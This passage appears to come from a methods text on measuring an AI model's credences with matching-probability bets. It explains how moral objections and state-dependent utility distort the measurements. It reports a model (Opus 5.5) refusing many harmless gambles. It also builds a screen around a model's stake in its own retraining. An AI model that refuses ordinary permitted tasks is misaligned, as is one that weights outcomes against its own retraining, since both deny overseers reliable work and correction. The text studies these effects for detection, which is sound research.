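A model may refuse to bet that a patient will die because it considers such bets wrong. It could refuse in the same way whether it thought the death certain or almost impossible, so the refusal is not evidence of its credence. An observer who counts the refusal as a preference for the other option will infer a credence near zero.

Some objections are matters of degree. Suppose betting on the death costs the agent a fixed amount of utility c, and the prize adds D in either state. The agent is indifferent when p·D − c = m·D, so

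m = p − c/D.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in death, linear utility, and an objection to betting on death worth 20 points. Its matching probability for death is 0.30 if the prize is 100 points and 0.48 if it is 1,000. If it has no objection to betting on survival, its matching probability for survival is 0.50 with either prize. With the smaller prize, the two matching probabilities add up to 0.80 instead of 1, so this distortion, unlike the teacher's, can be detected by offering bets on both sides. If the objection is an absolute prohibition rather than a fixed penalty, no prize is large enough to overcome it.

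Stating the probability in the prompt can confirm the explanation. If the prompt gives a fictional patient a 90% chance of dying, and the model still prefers a draw with 10 winning tickets to a bet on the death, low credence is probably not the reason. Refusals are harder to interpret, because Opus 5.5 refused many of Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles even when they had nothing to do with death or harm.

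The researcher can often avoid the objection by offering only bets on survival and subtracting the matching probability from 1, but then can't check the result against bets on death. The researcher can also replace the bet with a decision that nobody would find distasteful, such as whether to reserve an intensive-care bed. Giving the winnings to the patient's family may remove the objection too, but it is less suitable because the family may need the money more if the patient dies, so the value of the prize would again depend on the event.

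### A practical screen

Suppose a model's matching probability is 0.60 for the event that its developer will retrain it this month. A researcher can check whether this number reflects the model's credence.

1. Measure the matching probability of the opposite event. If the two add up to much less than 1, the model may object to one of the bets or dislike unknown chances. A sum of 1 does not rule out state-dependent utility.
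2. Change the size of the prize, and then its kind, for instance from computing time to a donation. If the matching probability moves, at least one of the prizes probably changes in value with the event.
3. Change who receives the prize, choosing people or causes that the event doesn't affect.
4. Replace the event with an emotionally flat one of the same likelihood. The prompt could list ten copies of the model, including the one answering, and say that the developer will pick three by lot. In one version the developer retrains those three, and in the other it gives them new serial numbers.

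The last check matters most because a model that cared less about everything after retraining might discount every prize and beneficiary equally, and so pass the other three. Suppose a model's matching probability is 0.30 for a new serial number but 0.46 for retraining. The chance is 30% in both versions, but the odds implied by 0.46 are about twice those implied by 0.30, so the prize appears to be worth twice as much after retraining. Correcting for this halves the odds behind the original 0.60, from 1.5 to 0.75, which gives a credence of about 0.43.

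This correction assumes that the model believes the stated 30% in both versions. But caring about an event can also change the belief, as when voters overrate their own candidate's chances. If the model thinks it is more likely to be picked when the lot decides whether it is retrained, 0.46 is its credence and needs no correction. The researcher can check for this by asking the model in a separate context how likely it is to be picked, or by using Tsakas's 2021 test, which responds to the value of the prize but not to the belief.
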